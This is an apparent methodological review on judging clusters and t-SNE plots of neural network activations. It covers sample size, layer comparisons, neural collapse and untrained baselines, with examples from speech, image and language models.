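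These calculations assume independent points, but successive speech frames are not independent. Yang and Tang (2024), in *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation*, tuned a model that finds phone boundaries in TIMIT and chose an average phone length of 8.1 frames. At that length, the 107,620 frames in the 2017 study contain about 13,300 spoken phones. If k-means keeps the frames of each spoken phone together, a cluster of 215 frames contains about 27 spoken phones. In the example, "z" would then win about 14% of the time, almost as often as with 10 independent frames.

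Points from a common source can form their own clusters. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a t-SNE plot of the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations contained several tiny clusters, each made up of a single family. The speech frames in the 2017 study come from 400 utterances of about 269 frames each, so all 30 neighbours of a frame could come from the same utterance, and a small cluster in a t-SNE plot of these frames may contain only one speaker saying one word.

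One remedy is to average the frames of each spoken phone into a single point, as *SpidR* did. Another is to test on new speakers. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) reduces activations to 36 dimensions using one set of speakers and computes silhouette scores for phones on another, so patterns specific to the first set can't raise the score.

### Layers that reduce the number of frames

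With its normal strides, DeepSpeech2 turns the 107,620 input frames into 53,821 after cnn1 and 25,469 after cnn2. K-means with k = 500 would give clusters averaging 215, 108 and 51 frames. Using the same k, pruning threshold and perplexity for all three would in effect apply different settings to each.

Strides reduce the number of frames in each spoken phone, so a phone that lasts eight frames at the input has about two after cnn2. If the frames of one spoken phone are each other's nearest neighbours, a perplexity of 30 covers frames from about four spoken phones at the input and about 15 after cnn2. t-SNE might therefore show small groups at the input and larger ones after cnn2, even if both layers separated phones equally well.

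Shuffling the labels of individual frames gives a higher baseline purity for clusters of 51 frames than for clusters of 215. But clusters of both sizes contain roughly 27 spoken phones, so the purity expected by chance may hardly differ. Shifting the labels instead of shuffling them avoids exaggerating the difference.

Belinkov and Glass call the comparison across strided layers "not entirely fair". Without strides, probe accuracy changes less across layers, which they attribute to the probe's larger training set and finer timing. Because removing strides also changes the network's outputs, one could instead keep the strides and use only the earlier layers' frames that match the later layers' frames in time. This equalises the number of points, although each frame after cnn2 still summarises a longer stretch of sound.

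Duplicating frames to match the number of frames in two representations adds no information. Yang and Tang had an activation every 20 milliseconds and a spectrogram frame every 10, so they duplicated each activation to align the two. This is harmless for finding boundaries, but in t-SNE a perplexity of 30 would cover only about 15 different activations, and k-means clusters would seem to be supported by twice as much evidence as they are.

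### The HuBERT measurements

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) has the most systematic measurements of how sample size affects speech clusters. HuBERT is a speech model that learns without transcripts. Hsu and colleagues clustered frames of speech with k-means, masked some frames, and trained the model to predict the masked frames' clusters. They then clustered its hidden activations and trained a second model to predict these better clusters.

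They compared the clusters with phone labels, which a speech recogniser had aligned to the recordings, using three scores:

- **Phone purity** is purity with phones as the classes.
- **Cluster purity** is the matching inverse purity, which falls when phones are scattered over many clusters.
- **Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI)** is the share of the uncertainty about a frame's phone that disappears once its cluster is known.

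For phones y and clusters z,

PNMI = I(y; z) / H(y) = 1 − H(y|z) / H(y)

where H(y|z) is the uncertainty about the phone that remains. If two phones are equally common and each cluster is 90% one phone and 10% the other, phone purity is 0.90 but PNMI is only 0.53.

Hsu and colleagues warn that phone purity is less meaningful for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters. PNMI has the same weakness, since it also reaches 1 if every frame has its own cluster. For large random clusters, the mutual information expected by chance is about (J − 1)(k − 1)/2N, where J is the number of phones, k the number of clusters and N the number of independent frames. Using a quarter of the frames therefore gives about four times as much mutual information by chance.

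Hsu and colleagues fitted k-means to 1, 10 and 100 hours of speech and scored the clusters on separate recordings. The input was either 39 standard measurements of the sound spectrum (MFCCs) or the 768-number activations from layer 6 of the first HuBERT model. The table gives the mean PNMI and standard deviation over ten trials.

| Input | k | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
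| MFCCs | 100 | 0.251 ± 0.001 | 0.253 ± 0.001 | 0.253 ± 0.001 |
| MFCCs | 500 | 0.283 ± 0.001 | 0.285 ± 0.000 | 0.287 ± 0.001 |
| HuBERT layer 6 | 100 | 0.563 ± 0.012 | 0.561 ± 0.012 | 0.575 ± 0.008 |
| HuBERT layer 6 | 500 | 0.680 ± 0.005 | 0.684 ± 0.003 | 0.686 ± 0.004 |

Increasing the data from one hour of speech to 100 raised PNMI by at most 0.012. But even one hour is a large sample, because HuBERT produces an activation every 20 milliseconds. An hour therefore gives 180,000 activations, or 360 per cluster at k = 500. The HuBERT results don't cover samples as small as the 2017 study's, which had 18 minutes of speech and 215 frames per cluster.

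The small standard deviations show that the score is stable, but not that the clusters are. Two runs could produce different clusters that are equally informative about the phones. Computing the adjusted Rand index between runs would directly test whether the clusters are stable.

The cluster count matters much more than the amount of data. With 100 hours of data, going from 100 to 500 clusters raised PNMI by 0.111 for HuBERT but only 0.034 for MFCCs. Some increase is automatic, but the larger gain for HuBERT suggests its finer clusters separate phones that the coarse ones mix. For MFCCs, phone purity rose only slightly, from 0.335 to 0.356, while cluster purity fell from 0.099 to 0.031, so most phones were spread over many more clusters.

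Hsu and colleagues then clustered the input to the first transformer layer and the output of all 12 layers in both models, with k = 100, 500 and 1,000. The first model's scores peaked around layer 6 and dropped sharply in the last few layers, while the second model's generally improved with depth. The second model's best layer scored higher than the first's on phone purity and PNMI but slightly lower on cluster purity. In a separate comparison at k = 500, PNMI was 0.637 for layer 6 of the first model and 0.704 for layer 9 of the second. The 0.637 is lower than the table's figure for the same layer and k, so scores should be compared only within the same set of results.

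### Speech units after HuBERT

Many speech systems now use k-means clusters as "units", a kind of alphabet learned from sound. *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders* (2026) tested from 500 to 10,000 units in four Indian languages. Phoneme purity rose from 0.336 to 0.539 in Bengali and from 0.303 to 0.474 in Tamil, while cluster purity fell from 0.123 to 0.049 and from 0.140 to 0.055. (Phonemes are the sound categories that distinguish words in a language.)

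The word error rate for speech rebuilt from the units also fell as k rose. A larger k does not guarantee this, so the drop is better evidence than purity that the extra units carry useful detail. The paper concludes that phonetic resolution largely determines how intelligible the speech is. The correlation alone is weak support for this conclusion, since more units could also preserve other details that help listeners.

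The kind of speech used to fit k-means can matter more than the amount. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) fitted 100 clusters to 30 hours of either neutral or emotional speech and then applied them to TIMIT. The distribution of cluster frequencies was nearly identical either way for HuBERT, but changed substantially for the last layer of another model, data2vec. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) also fitted k-means to different datasets and found that units matched phonemes similarly each time, and more finely with more clusters. That comparison relies on charts, so small changes could be hard to see.

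PNMI is still used, but newer work pairs it with other scores. *DiscoPhon* (2026), a benchmark for discovering phonemes, notes that PNMI depends on timing as well as the quality of the units. If a good unit starts a few frames late, some of its frames have the previous phone's label. The benchmark therefore also converts the units into a sequence of phones and counts the errors in it.

### Repeating the analysis on subsamples

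The most direct way to see how much the groups depend on sample size is to repeat the analysis on subsamples of several sizes. Researchers should draw whole recordings, or preferably whole speakers, instead of individual frames. For the development set in the 2017 study, the settings could look like this:

| Utterances | Frames | Frames per cluster at k = 500 | k for 215 frames per cluster | Perplexity in proportion |
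| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13,450 | 27 | 63 | 30 |
| 100 | 26,900 | 54 | 125 | 60 |
| 200 | 53,800 | 108 | 250 | 120 |
| 400 | 107,620 | 215 | 500 | 240 |

Testing the effect of sample size requires several random samples at each size and two versions of each method. For k-means, one version keeps k at 500 and the other keeps the number of frames per cluster fixed. To compare clusterings with the same k, researchers can assign one held-out set of frames to the nearest centroids from each run and compute the adjusted Rand index between the assignments. For t-SNE, one version keeps perplexity at 30 and the other raises it in proportion to sample size. If a group splits in larger samples at a perplexity of 30 but stays whole when perplexity rises, the fixed perplexity caused the split.

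A group that appears only in the full sample may still be real. A phone with 22 frames would have about three left in an eighth of the data, too few to form a visible group. A group can also persist at every sample size without having a gap around it, as the evenly filled line shows. Running the same test on a null baseline shows how much persistence to expect when there are no groups.

Researchers should compare which points stay together, because the overall layout can mislead. *Resampling and averaging coordinates on data* (2024) plotted many subsamples of a set of blood cells and aligned the plots. The plots varied far more with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Some of that variation is harmless, since t-SNE can move an intact group to another part of the page. Conversely, *ibUMAP* (2026) reports that when analysts cluster the points in a UMAP plot, the clusters can change between reruns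 even though the overall layout looks similar.

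## Comparing layers by their apparent groups

K-means and t-SNE depend on distances between activations, and a layer can change those distances drastically without losing any information. So if groups appear in the plot of one layer and fade at the next, the network has not necessarily gained information about the labels and then lost it.

### Hiding groups with an invertible map

Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each of 200 inputs, 100 in class A and 100 in class B. The first number is 0 for class A and 10 for class B. The second runs from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01 within each class, so it is unrelated to the label. The next layer multiplies the first number by 0.01 and the second by 100. This linear map is invertible, because multiplying the first number by 100 and the second by 0.01 restores the original activations.

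| | Before the map | After the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to nearest point of the same class | 0.01 | 1 |
| Distance to nearest point of the other class | 10 | 0.1 |
| Purity of k-means with k = 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Silhouette score of the two classes | 0.97 | About 0 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 100% | 100% |

t-SNE would show two separate groups before the map and one string of mixed colours after it. k-means would cut that string in the middle. A linear probe would only need its threshold on the first number changed from 5 to 0.05. The reverse map would make two clean groups appear without adding any information.

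A layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so it cannot add information about the input as a whole. However, attention and recurrent connections can add information from other positions to the activation at a single position.

*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) compared probes with t-SNE plots in a network that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Probe accuracy on test images rose until layer 30 and changed little after that. But the groups in the t-SNE plot still overlapped a lot at layer 30, and cats and dogs were connected even at layer 56. The plot did not show ten well-separated clusters until layer 60, the network's output. Most of the visible separation therefore appeared after probe accuracy had nearly stopped rising.

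Hoyt and Owen also saw groups fade in a network that classifies pictures of clothing. Up to layer 49, images of bags formed two widely separated clusters, one containing purses with raised handles and the other containing clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by layer 163 or 173. Hoyt and Owen point out that training doesn't reward the network for distinguishing the two kinds of bag. The network may have lost the distinction, or the distinction may have become too small for t-SNE to show. A probe trained to tell the two kinds apart at each layer could settle this, but Hoyt and Owen don't report one.

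### Width, length and normalisation

Layers often differ in width, meaning how many numbers they produce, and this affects the silhouette score. Two round groups with centres 10 standard deviations apart, which scored about 0.02 in 1,000 dimensions, would score about 0.25 in 64 dimensions and 0.05 in 512. The first and last convolutional layers of VGG-16, a common image network, have 64 and 512 channels, so the silhouette score could fall across its layers simply because the layers get wider.

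Changes in vector length matter if they are uneven, as when a layer makes a few activations far longer than the rest. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) found such a difference between the first token of a text and later tokens in the language models GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B. According to the ICLR Blogposts version of the work, the first token's activation is very long in the middle layers but not at the beginning or end. A few first tokens could therefore squash the other points together, but only in plots of the middle layers. Ning and colleagues often left out the first token for this reason.

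Scaling activations to unit length also removes this problem, but scaling without centring hides more at layers where the shared offset is larger.

Many networks also rescale activations with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, for example, gives each channel a learned mean and spread. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. At each layer, they ran k-means with 2 to 15 clusters and picked the k with the best Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of clusters with the distances between their centroids.

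With batch normalisation, the best k rose, levelled off, and then reached 10, the number of classes, near the end of the network. Without it, the best k fell sharply in the middle layers and rose to 10 again at the end. A researcher who saw only the second network might think that its layers separated the classes, mixed them and then separated them again. The two versions also differed in test accuracy (86% and 79%), so normalisation may have affected the clusters partly by helping the network learn.

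### Hidden subclasses in image networks

In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) compared clusters with probes across many layers. Their datasets were parts of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with four subclasses in each broad class. One of these datasets, entity-13, has 13 broad classes, such as "bird" and "garment". They trained networks on the broad labels only and tested whether clustering could recover the subclasses.

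At each layer, they scaled the activations of validation images to unit length and clustered the images of each broad class separately, using one to ten times as many clusters as subclasses. They chose Ward clustering because it always gives the same result on the same data and did at least as well as k-means in a preliminary test. On the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, both methods had purities of 0.36 to 0.38 on all three datasets. With four equally common subclasses, purity is at least 0.25, and four random groups of 50 images would score about 0.31, so these clusters matched the subclasses only weakly.

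Purity and adjusted mutual information (AMI) followed very similar trends, and both generally rose with depth. In ResNet-50, the accuracy of a linear probe for the subclasses rose almost steadily, but the clustering scores varied much more, even between layers in the same block. A drop in AMI from one layer to the next therefore didn't mean that the subclasses had become harder to decode.

The layer with the best clusters depended on the network's design. Subclass AMI peaked at the end of ResNet-50 but at the first of three fully connected layers in VGG-16. When Nguyen and Kornblith added batch normalisation to VGG-16, AMI rose in the intermediate layers and the peak moved to an earlier layer, but the highest AMI stayed the same. Accuracy on the broad classes of entity-13 also hardly changed (86.3% without batch normalisation and 86.6% with it). This makes it hard to conclude much from which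 layer of a network has the clearest groups. Layer normalisation raised AMI less, but that network was only 77.2% accurate, so the comparison is less reliable.

Nguyen and Kornblith also shuffled the hierarchy by assigning each subclass of entity-13 to a random broad class, so one broad class might contain a bird, a coat and a boat. AMI rose across the layers of both networks, with the largest increase usually near the end. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that a network has to learn separate features for each subclass when the subclasses have little in common, whereas it can recognise a bird from features that all birds share.

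The shuffle also made the clustering task easier, since a bird and a coat look more different than two birds do. Even clusters of the raw pixels might match the shuffled subclasses better than the original ones. The larger gains near the end of the networks suggest that training contributed too, but a score for the raw pixels would show how much of the gain came from the images.

Repeated training runs gave almost the same AMI at each layer but often grouped the images differently. The adjusted Rand index between their clusterings was low at most layers. The main exception was the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled data, where AMI was also high.

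Two clusterings can get equal scores but group the images differently. Suppose four images belong to subclass A and four to subclass B. One run returns {A1, A2, A3, B1} and {A4, B2, B3, B4}. Another returns {A2, A3, A4, B4} and {A1, B1, B2, B3}. Both have a purity of 0.75 and the same AMI with the subclasses, but the adjusted Rand index between them is −0.17, slightly worse than chance. One training run may be fairly representative if a researcher only reports how well a layer's clusters match the labels, but describing individual clusters as something the network has learned requires checking that they reappear in other runs.

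AMI at a given layer also fluctuated substantially throughout training in most of the VGG-16 networks, so a small difference between two layers could reverse at another checkpoint.

### Neural collapse

In classifiers, the training objective can create clear groups in the last layers. A classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, and training pushes the correct class's score above the others. Differences between members of the same class don't help separate these scores. Even after every training image is classified correctly, training keeps lowering the loss by moving the activations for each class towards a single point.

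Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this tendency neural collapse. They measured it in three network designs on seven image datasets, and described four parts:

1. The activations of each class converge to their class mean.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, once the overall mean is subtracted. For C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes.
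3. The weight vectors of the final classifier line up with the class means.
4. The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

A common measure of the first part is

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of activations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † is the pseudoinverse (an inverse that ignores directions without variation) and tr adds up the diagonal. For two classes on a line, with means at 0 and 10 and a variance of 1 within each, Σ_B is 25 and NC1 is 1/25/2 = 0.02.

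*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) tracked NC1 in networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each. Over training, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on handwritten digits and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. Once training had begun, NC1 also fell from each layer to the next. Groups can therefore get tighter with depth even when every layer has the same width. But NC1 excludes variation in directions where the class means don't differ, while k-means and t-SNE include it, so a low NC1 doesn't guarantee clearly separated groups in a plot.

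If a layer has fully collapsed, k-means with one cluster per class can recover the labels perfectly, and a t-SNE plot should show a separate group of points for each class. These groups are weak evidence that the classes are natural ones. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites an earlier experiment with random labels as support for the view that collapse can happen whatever the inputs are like. With random labels, the groups in the plot would correspond to meaningless classes.

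Collapse on training data also may not carry over to new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it did not appear on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In several other settings, stronger collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. Plots meant to show what a classifier has learned should therefore use held-out inputs, as Hoyt and Owen did for clothing.

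Collapse does not necessarily erase finer distinctions either. Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, for instance airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. A PCA plot of the last layer showed five clusters. When they ran t-SNE on each merged class separately, the class split into its two original classes. They ran k-means with k = 2 on each t-SNE plot, which gave ten new labels, and trained a linear probe on the activations to predict these labels. After they matched each new label to the best-fitting original class, the probe was over 93% accurate on the ten original classes.

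The differences within each merged class were tiny compared with those between merged classes, but still informative. Yang and colleagues saw the finer groups in two network designs but not in VGG, and some training settings made them clearer than others. Similarity also affected which objects formed separate groups. In a network trained on broad classes of related objects, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but were separate from buses and trains.

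The loss function can also change the late layers. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained ResNet-50 with squared error instead of the more usual cross-entropy, subclass AMI was similar through most of the network but dropped in the last few layers.

### Language models from 2025 and 2026

Language models learn to predict the next token, so their late layers may similarly group inputs by the token the model is about to produce. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) studied five models answering multiple-choice questions. They found that groups for the answer letters appeared abruptly between two adjacent layers in the activations at the last token of each prompt. The table shows their results on a set of science questions, with k = 4 for k-means.

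| Model | Silhouette | Adjusted Rand index | Early decoding accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.02 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.78 | 0.26 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 0.11 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.01 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.78 |

This comparison avoids several of the problems above because both layers have the same width and the comparison uses the same inputs, labels and k. The t-SNE plots changed in the same way, from mixed colours to more distinct clusters. However, the jump is probably slightly inflated because Coskun and colleagues chose the pair of layers partly by looking for a rise in how often near neighbours share a label.

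Early decoding reads the answer directly from the intermediate layer, apparently without training a probe. Low accuracy may therefore mean that the answer is present in a form that this readout can't use. In Mistral, the silhouette score before the jump was only 0.04, but early decoding was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so some of the information was present before the groups appeared.

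*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a similar jump in three model families when a concept was inserted at one of ten positions. In PCA plots, activations for the ten positions largely overlapped at one layer and formed ten separate clusters at the next. K-means accuracy was already above chance at the earlier layer, so the plots made the change look more complete than it was.

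The results for emotions are less clear. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) gave seven language models 36,308 Reddit comments, each labeled with one of 27 emotions or "neutral". They asked each model to name the emotion and took the activation at the end of the prompt at every layer. They then scaled the activations to unit length and clustered them using k-means with k = 28.

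AMI peaked at only 0.171 to 0.213, between 76% and 94% of the way through the models. At those layers, linear probes had macro F1 scores (the average F1 over all labels) of 0.360 to 0.404, compared with about 0.02 for always answering "neutral". The probes could therefore decode the emotions fairly well even without clear clusters. Iyer and colleagues report probe scores only at the layer with the best clusters, so their results don't show whether probe accuracy rises and falls with AMI.

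They also varied k from 2 to 35 at the best layer. In all seven models, the silhouette score was highest at k = 2, where the clusters mostly separated positive from negative comments. Reaching 95% of the highest AMI took 13 to 17 clusters for the 28 labels, but only 2 to 4 for a coarser division into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. Using a single small k could therefore make a layer appear to represent only positive and negative feelings.

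Groups don't always become clearer with depth. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that silhouette scores for personality traits were higher in the shallow and middle layers of a language model and tended to fall in deeper ones. But the scores were computed from UMAP plots rather than the activations, so they are weak evidence of a decline.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same inputs and activation positions at every layer. The choice of position can matter more than the choice of model. For Llama-3.2-1B, Iyer and colleagues got a best AMI of 0.171 at the end of the prompt that asked for an emotion, and 0.106 without that prompt. When they kept the prompt but averaged over the comment's tokens, they got 0.045.

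Researchers should also preprocess every layer by the same rule, using each layer's own mean and spread. In the example with the invertible map, standardising both numbers makes the activations before and after the map identical, and k-means with k = 2 then recovers the two classes. Maps that mix the numbers require whitening, which also removes the correlations between them. If the activations are whitened both before and after an invertible linear map, the distances between points are the same. But whitening amplifies faint noise and requires far more points than dimensions. With 500 centroids in 1,760 dimensions, it would typically put all the centroids the same distance apart.

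The number of points, the perplexity, and the ranges of cluster counts and pruning thresholds should also be the same at every layer. Choosing the best k separately for each layer, as Potgieter and colleagues did, instead shows how finely each layer seems to be divided.

The raw input needs the same analysis, because groups in a later layer may already have been present in the input. For speech, the baseline could be the spectrogram, which already had fairly clean phone groups in the 2017 study, and for images it could be the pixels. For text, researchers can use the token vectors that enter the first layer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares clusters of words with human categories and gives a separate AMI for these input vectors. Across the layers of its language models, AMI ranged from near zero to about 0.5 and tended to rise with depth.

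For the emotion study, the first layer's input vector at the last token of the prompt would be useless as a baseline. Every prompt ends with the same token, so that input vector is the same for every comment, and any grouping in later layers looks like a gain. Averaging the input vectors of each comment's tokens would give a more informative baseline.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) compares layers with the input more directly. It clusters the tokens of a text at layer 0 with k-means and uses normalised mutual information (NMI) to measure how well those clusters agree with the clusters at each later layer. High agreement means that much of the later grouping was already present at layer 0. AMI would be safer than NMI for texts with few tokens.

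Finally, researchers should report probe accuracy beside each plot, using the same activations and measuring accuracy on held-out inputs. They should standardise the activations before fitting the probe, since probe training often penalises large weights. After the invertible map in the example, a probe fitted to unstandardised activations would need a weight 100 times as large to separate the classes equally well. If the groups fade but probe accuracy stays the same, the layer has rearranged the activations without making the label harder to decode. If accuracy falls too, the label has become harder to decode, though a more flexible probe might still find it.

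## Whether the groups were learned and whether the model uses them

A clear plot of one layer doesn't show where its groups came from. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained a small network to tell 4s from 9s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 24 units, and a t-SNE plot of its activations showed two well-separated groups, one for each digit. After Kumar removed the 95% of weights closest to zero, the groups in a new plot looked just as compact.

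Kumar took the first plot as confirmation that the network had learned a powerful representation, and the second as strong visual evidence that the remaining weights preserve its geometry. But Kumar doesn't plot the raw pixels or the same network before training, and either plot might also show two groups.

### Pixels and untrained networks

Both missing plots would probably show some separation. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues made such plots for all ten digits in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), using 2,000 test images and a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units. They scored each plot by its neighbourhood hit, the average share of a dot's six nearest neighbours that belong to its class. They also tested the same kind of network on SVHN, a set of colour images of house numbers.

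| Plotted data | MNIST | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 89.12% | – |
| Last hidden layer before training | 83.78% | 20.94% |
| Last hidden layer after training | 98.36% | 67% |

Rauber and colleagues' plot of the MNIST digits from an untrained network looked similar to their plot from the pixels, although they had first expected the network to separate the digits much less clearly. The plots are probably similar because each unit in an untrained layer starts from a random weighted sum of its inputs, and a large number of such sums roughly preserves the distances between images. Digits that form groups as pixels therefore still form groups in the hidden layer.

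How much a plot can reveal about learning thus depends on the data. Training added 15 percentage points on MNIST, where the untrained plot was already good, and 46 on SVHN, where the untrained plot was not far above the roughly 10% expected by chance. *t-SNE-CUDA* (2018) found a similar contrast in raw pixels, which form clear groups for MNIST but not for the photographs in CIFAR-10.

The digits 4 and 9 are harder to separate than most pairs. *Faster Convergence in Deep-Predictive-Coding Networks to Learn Deeper Representations* (2021) describes MNIST as largely separable in a t-SNE plot of raw pixels, but names 4 and 9 among the digits that look alike. Even so, *A quantitative Heppes Theorem and multivariate Bernoulli distributions* (2022) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier using 100 random projections of black-and-white pixels had an error of only 7.6% on this pair (guessing would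 give about 50%).

Kumar's layer is also much narrower than the one Rauber and colleagues used. One layer of random weights typically changes squared distances by about 4% with 1,000 units and 29% with 24 units, so an untrained version of Kumar's network would blur the digits more. Training may well have produced much of the clean separation in Kumar's plot, but we can't tell how much without the two missing plots.

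Clean groups in the second plot may come mostly from activations that the network ignores. The code printed in the paper removes weights from each layer separately. The output depends on a weighted sum of the 24 hidden activations, and removing 95% of those 24 weights leaves two. If Kumar used this code for the plot, 22 of the hidden units could no longer affect the output, but t-SNE still used all 24.

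Kumar reports that none of the 24 units was "dead" after the removal, but this only means that each unit gave a non-zero value for at least one image. The network's score on 4s and 9s fell only slightly, which is better evidence that the remaining weights are enough for the task than the plot is.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Untrained language models can also produce results that look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

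- **At initialisation.** The model has its original weights from before training.
- **Fully randomised.** Random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix.
- **Trained token vectors.** Random numbers replace everything except the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

As a control, they ran the trained model on fresh random noise instead of token vectors, so each occurrence of a word gave the model a different input.

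Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from example texts, then used it to judge whether the tokens highlighted in further examples activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored worse. Heap and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

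The trained models and their random versions had different features despite their similar scores. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if only one token activates the feature and 3 bits if eight tokens activate it equally. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers contain more abstract features. In the random versions, it tended to be lower, because most features responded to one or a few tokens, and it didn't rise in the same way.

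They offer two explanations for the high scores. Text may already contain sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create some of it. Their experiments with artificial data gave some support to both. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that a model learned the features, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

Heap and colleagues did not test k-means, but its baseline could be just as high. A random transformer starts from the same vector whenever it reads the same token, so activations for that token are likely to stay close together. K-means could then return many easily named clusters that each contain a single word. If the random transformer keeps trained token vectors, k-means might even group related words, because those vectors already place related words near each other. Nobody has measured how many such clusters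 a random transformer would give.

A method that looks at individual coordinates seems to have a much lower baseline in untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in small sets of raw activation dimensions. None of 175 features passed its threshold in untrained versions of two language models, and 11 passed in an untrained version of a third. Average scores were 0.60–0.68 for the untrained models and 0.76–0.84 for the trained ones. The lower baseline makes sense because random weights scramble individual coordinates but roughly preserve distances. K-means depends only on distances, so an untrained baseline is more important when using it.

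### Telling real clusters from decoys

In 2026, a researcher used k-means to look for features in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher collected nearly 25 million activations at layer 20 from the first 512 tokens of each of 50,000 documents. They centred the activations, scaled them to unit length and ran k-means with k = 64 on a sample of one million. They then split every cluster in two, five times over, to produce a tree with 2,048 clusters at the bottom.

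Many of the clusters were easy to describe. The first 64 included clusters of adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and drug codes. The noun cluster divided into physical and abstract nouns, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Several of the 2,048 smallest clusters contained the word "in", with separate clusters for "in" after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. Other splits made less sense. For example, when the verb cluster divided, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides.

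To check the clusters' coherence, the researcher gave an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 text snippets, each with one token highlighted. The real set contained the 20 snippets closest to one cluster's centroid, and the decoy set had one from each of 20 other clusters. Over 500 trials, the judge picked the real set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was already close to 97% with 64 clusters. For features from a sparse autoencoder, it was about 79%.

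The researcher suggests that unequal numbers of candidate snippets may explain the gap. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so the best 20 were the top 0.01%. The autoencoder had 65,536 features with only about 39 candidates each, so the best 20 were half of the candidates and included weak examples. Even with 2,048 clusters, each would have about 5,000 candidates, and the best 20 would be the top 0.4%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that clusters are more coherent than autoencoder features. A fairer comparison would draw 20 snippets at random from each cluster and each feature.

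The 97% also covers only snippets near the centre of each cluster. A cluster of 161,000 snippets can have 20 very similar ones near its centroid and unrelated ones everywhere else. The decoys are easy to spot too, because a judge who sees the same word highlighted 20 times can pick the real set without considering the word's meaning. Harder decoys would use the same word in both sets, for example "in" from one cluster against "in" from several, and would show whether the finer clusters capture anything beyond the word itself.

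The researcher's list of remaining tests includes stability across random seeds and a comparison with randomly initialised models. The comparison matters most here, because a random transformer would probably produce clusters of single words.

Earlier work had used clustering to find features in language models. ConceptX clustered language-model activations in 2022, and *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) used k-means centroids (k = 1,000) as concept vectors alongside sparse autoencoders. The researcher knew of no such work and named Rumbelow's method as the closest precedent.

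### Replacing an activation with a centroid

Coherent clusters may still have no effect on what a model does. To test this in Qwen, the researcher replaced the layer-20 activation at the last token of a prompt with one in the direction of a cluster's centroid. The new activation was as far from the overall mean as the original. The model then continued the text.

One prompt ended with the code "import java". Without a substitution, the model continued with ".io.InputStream", which completes the name of a standard Java class. When the researcher substituted the centroid of a cluster whose typical token is "org" at the start of a package name, the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", as if the last word had been "org". The other prompt ended with "was". When the researcher substituted the centroid of a cluster of sentence-ending full stops, the model continued with a capital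 letter, as if starting a new sentence.

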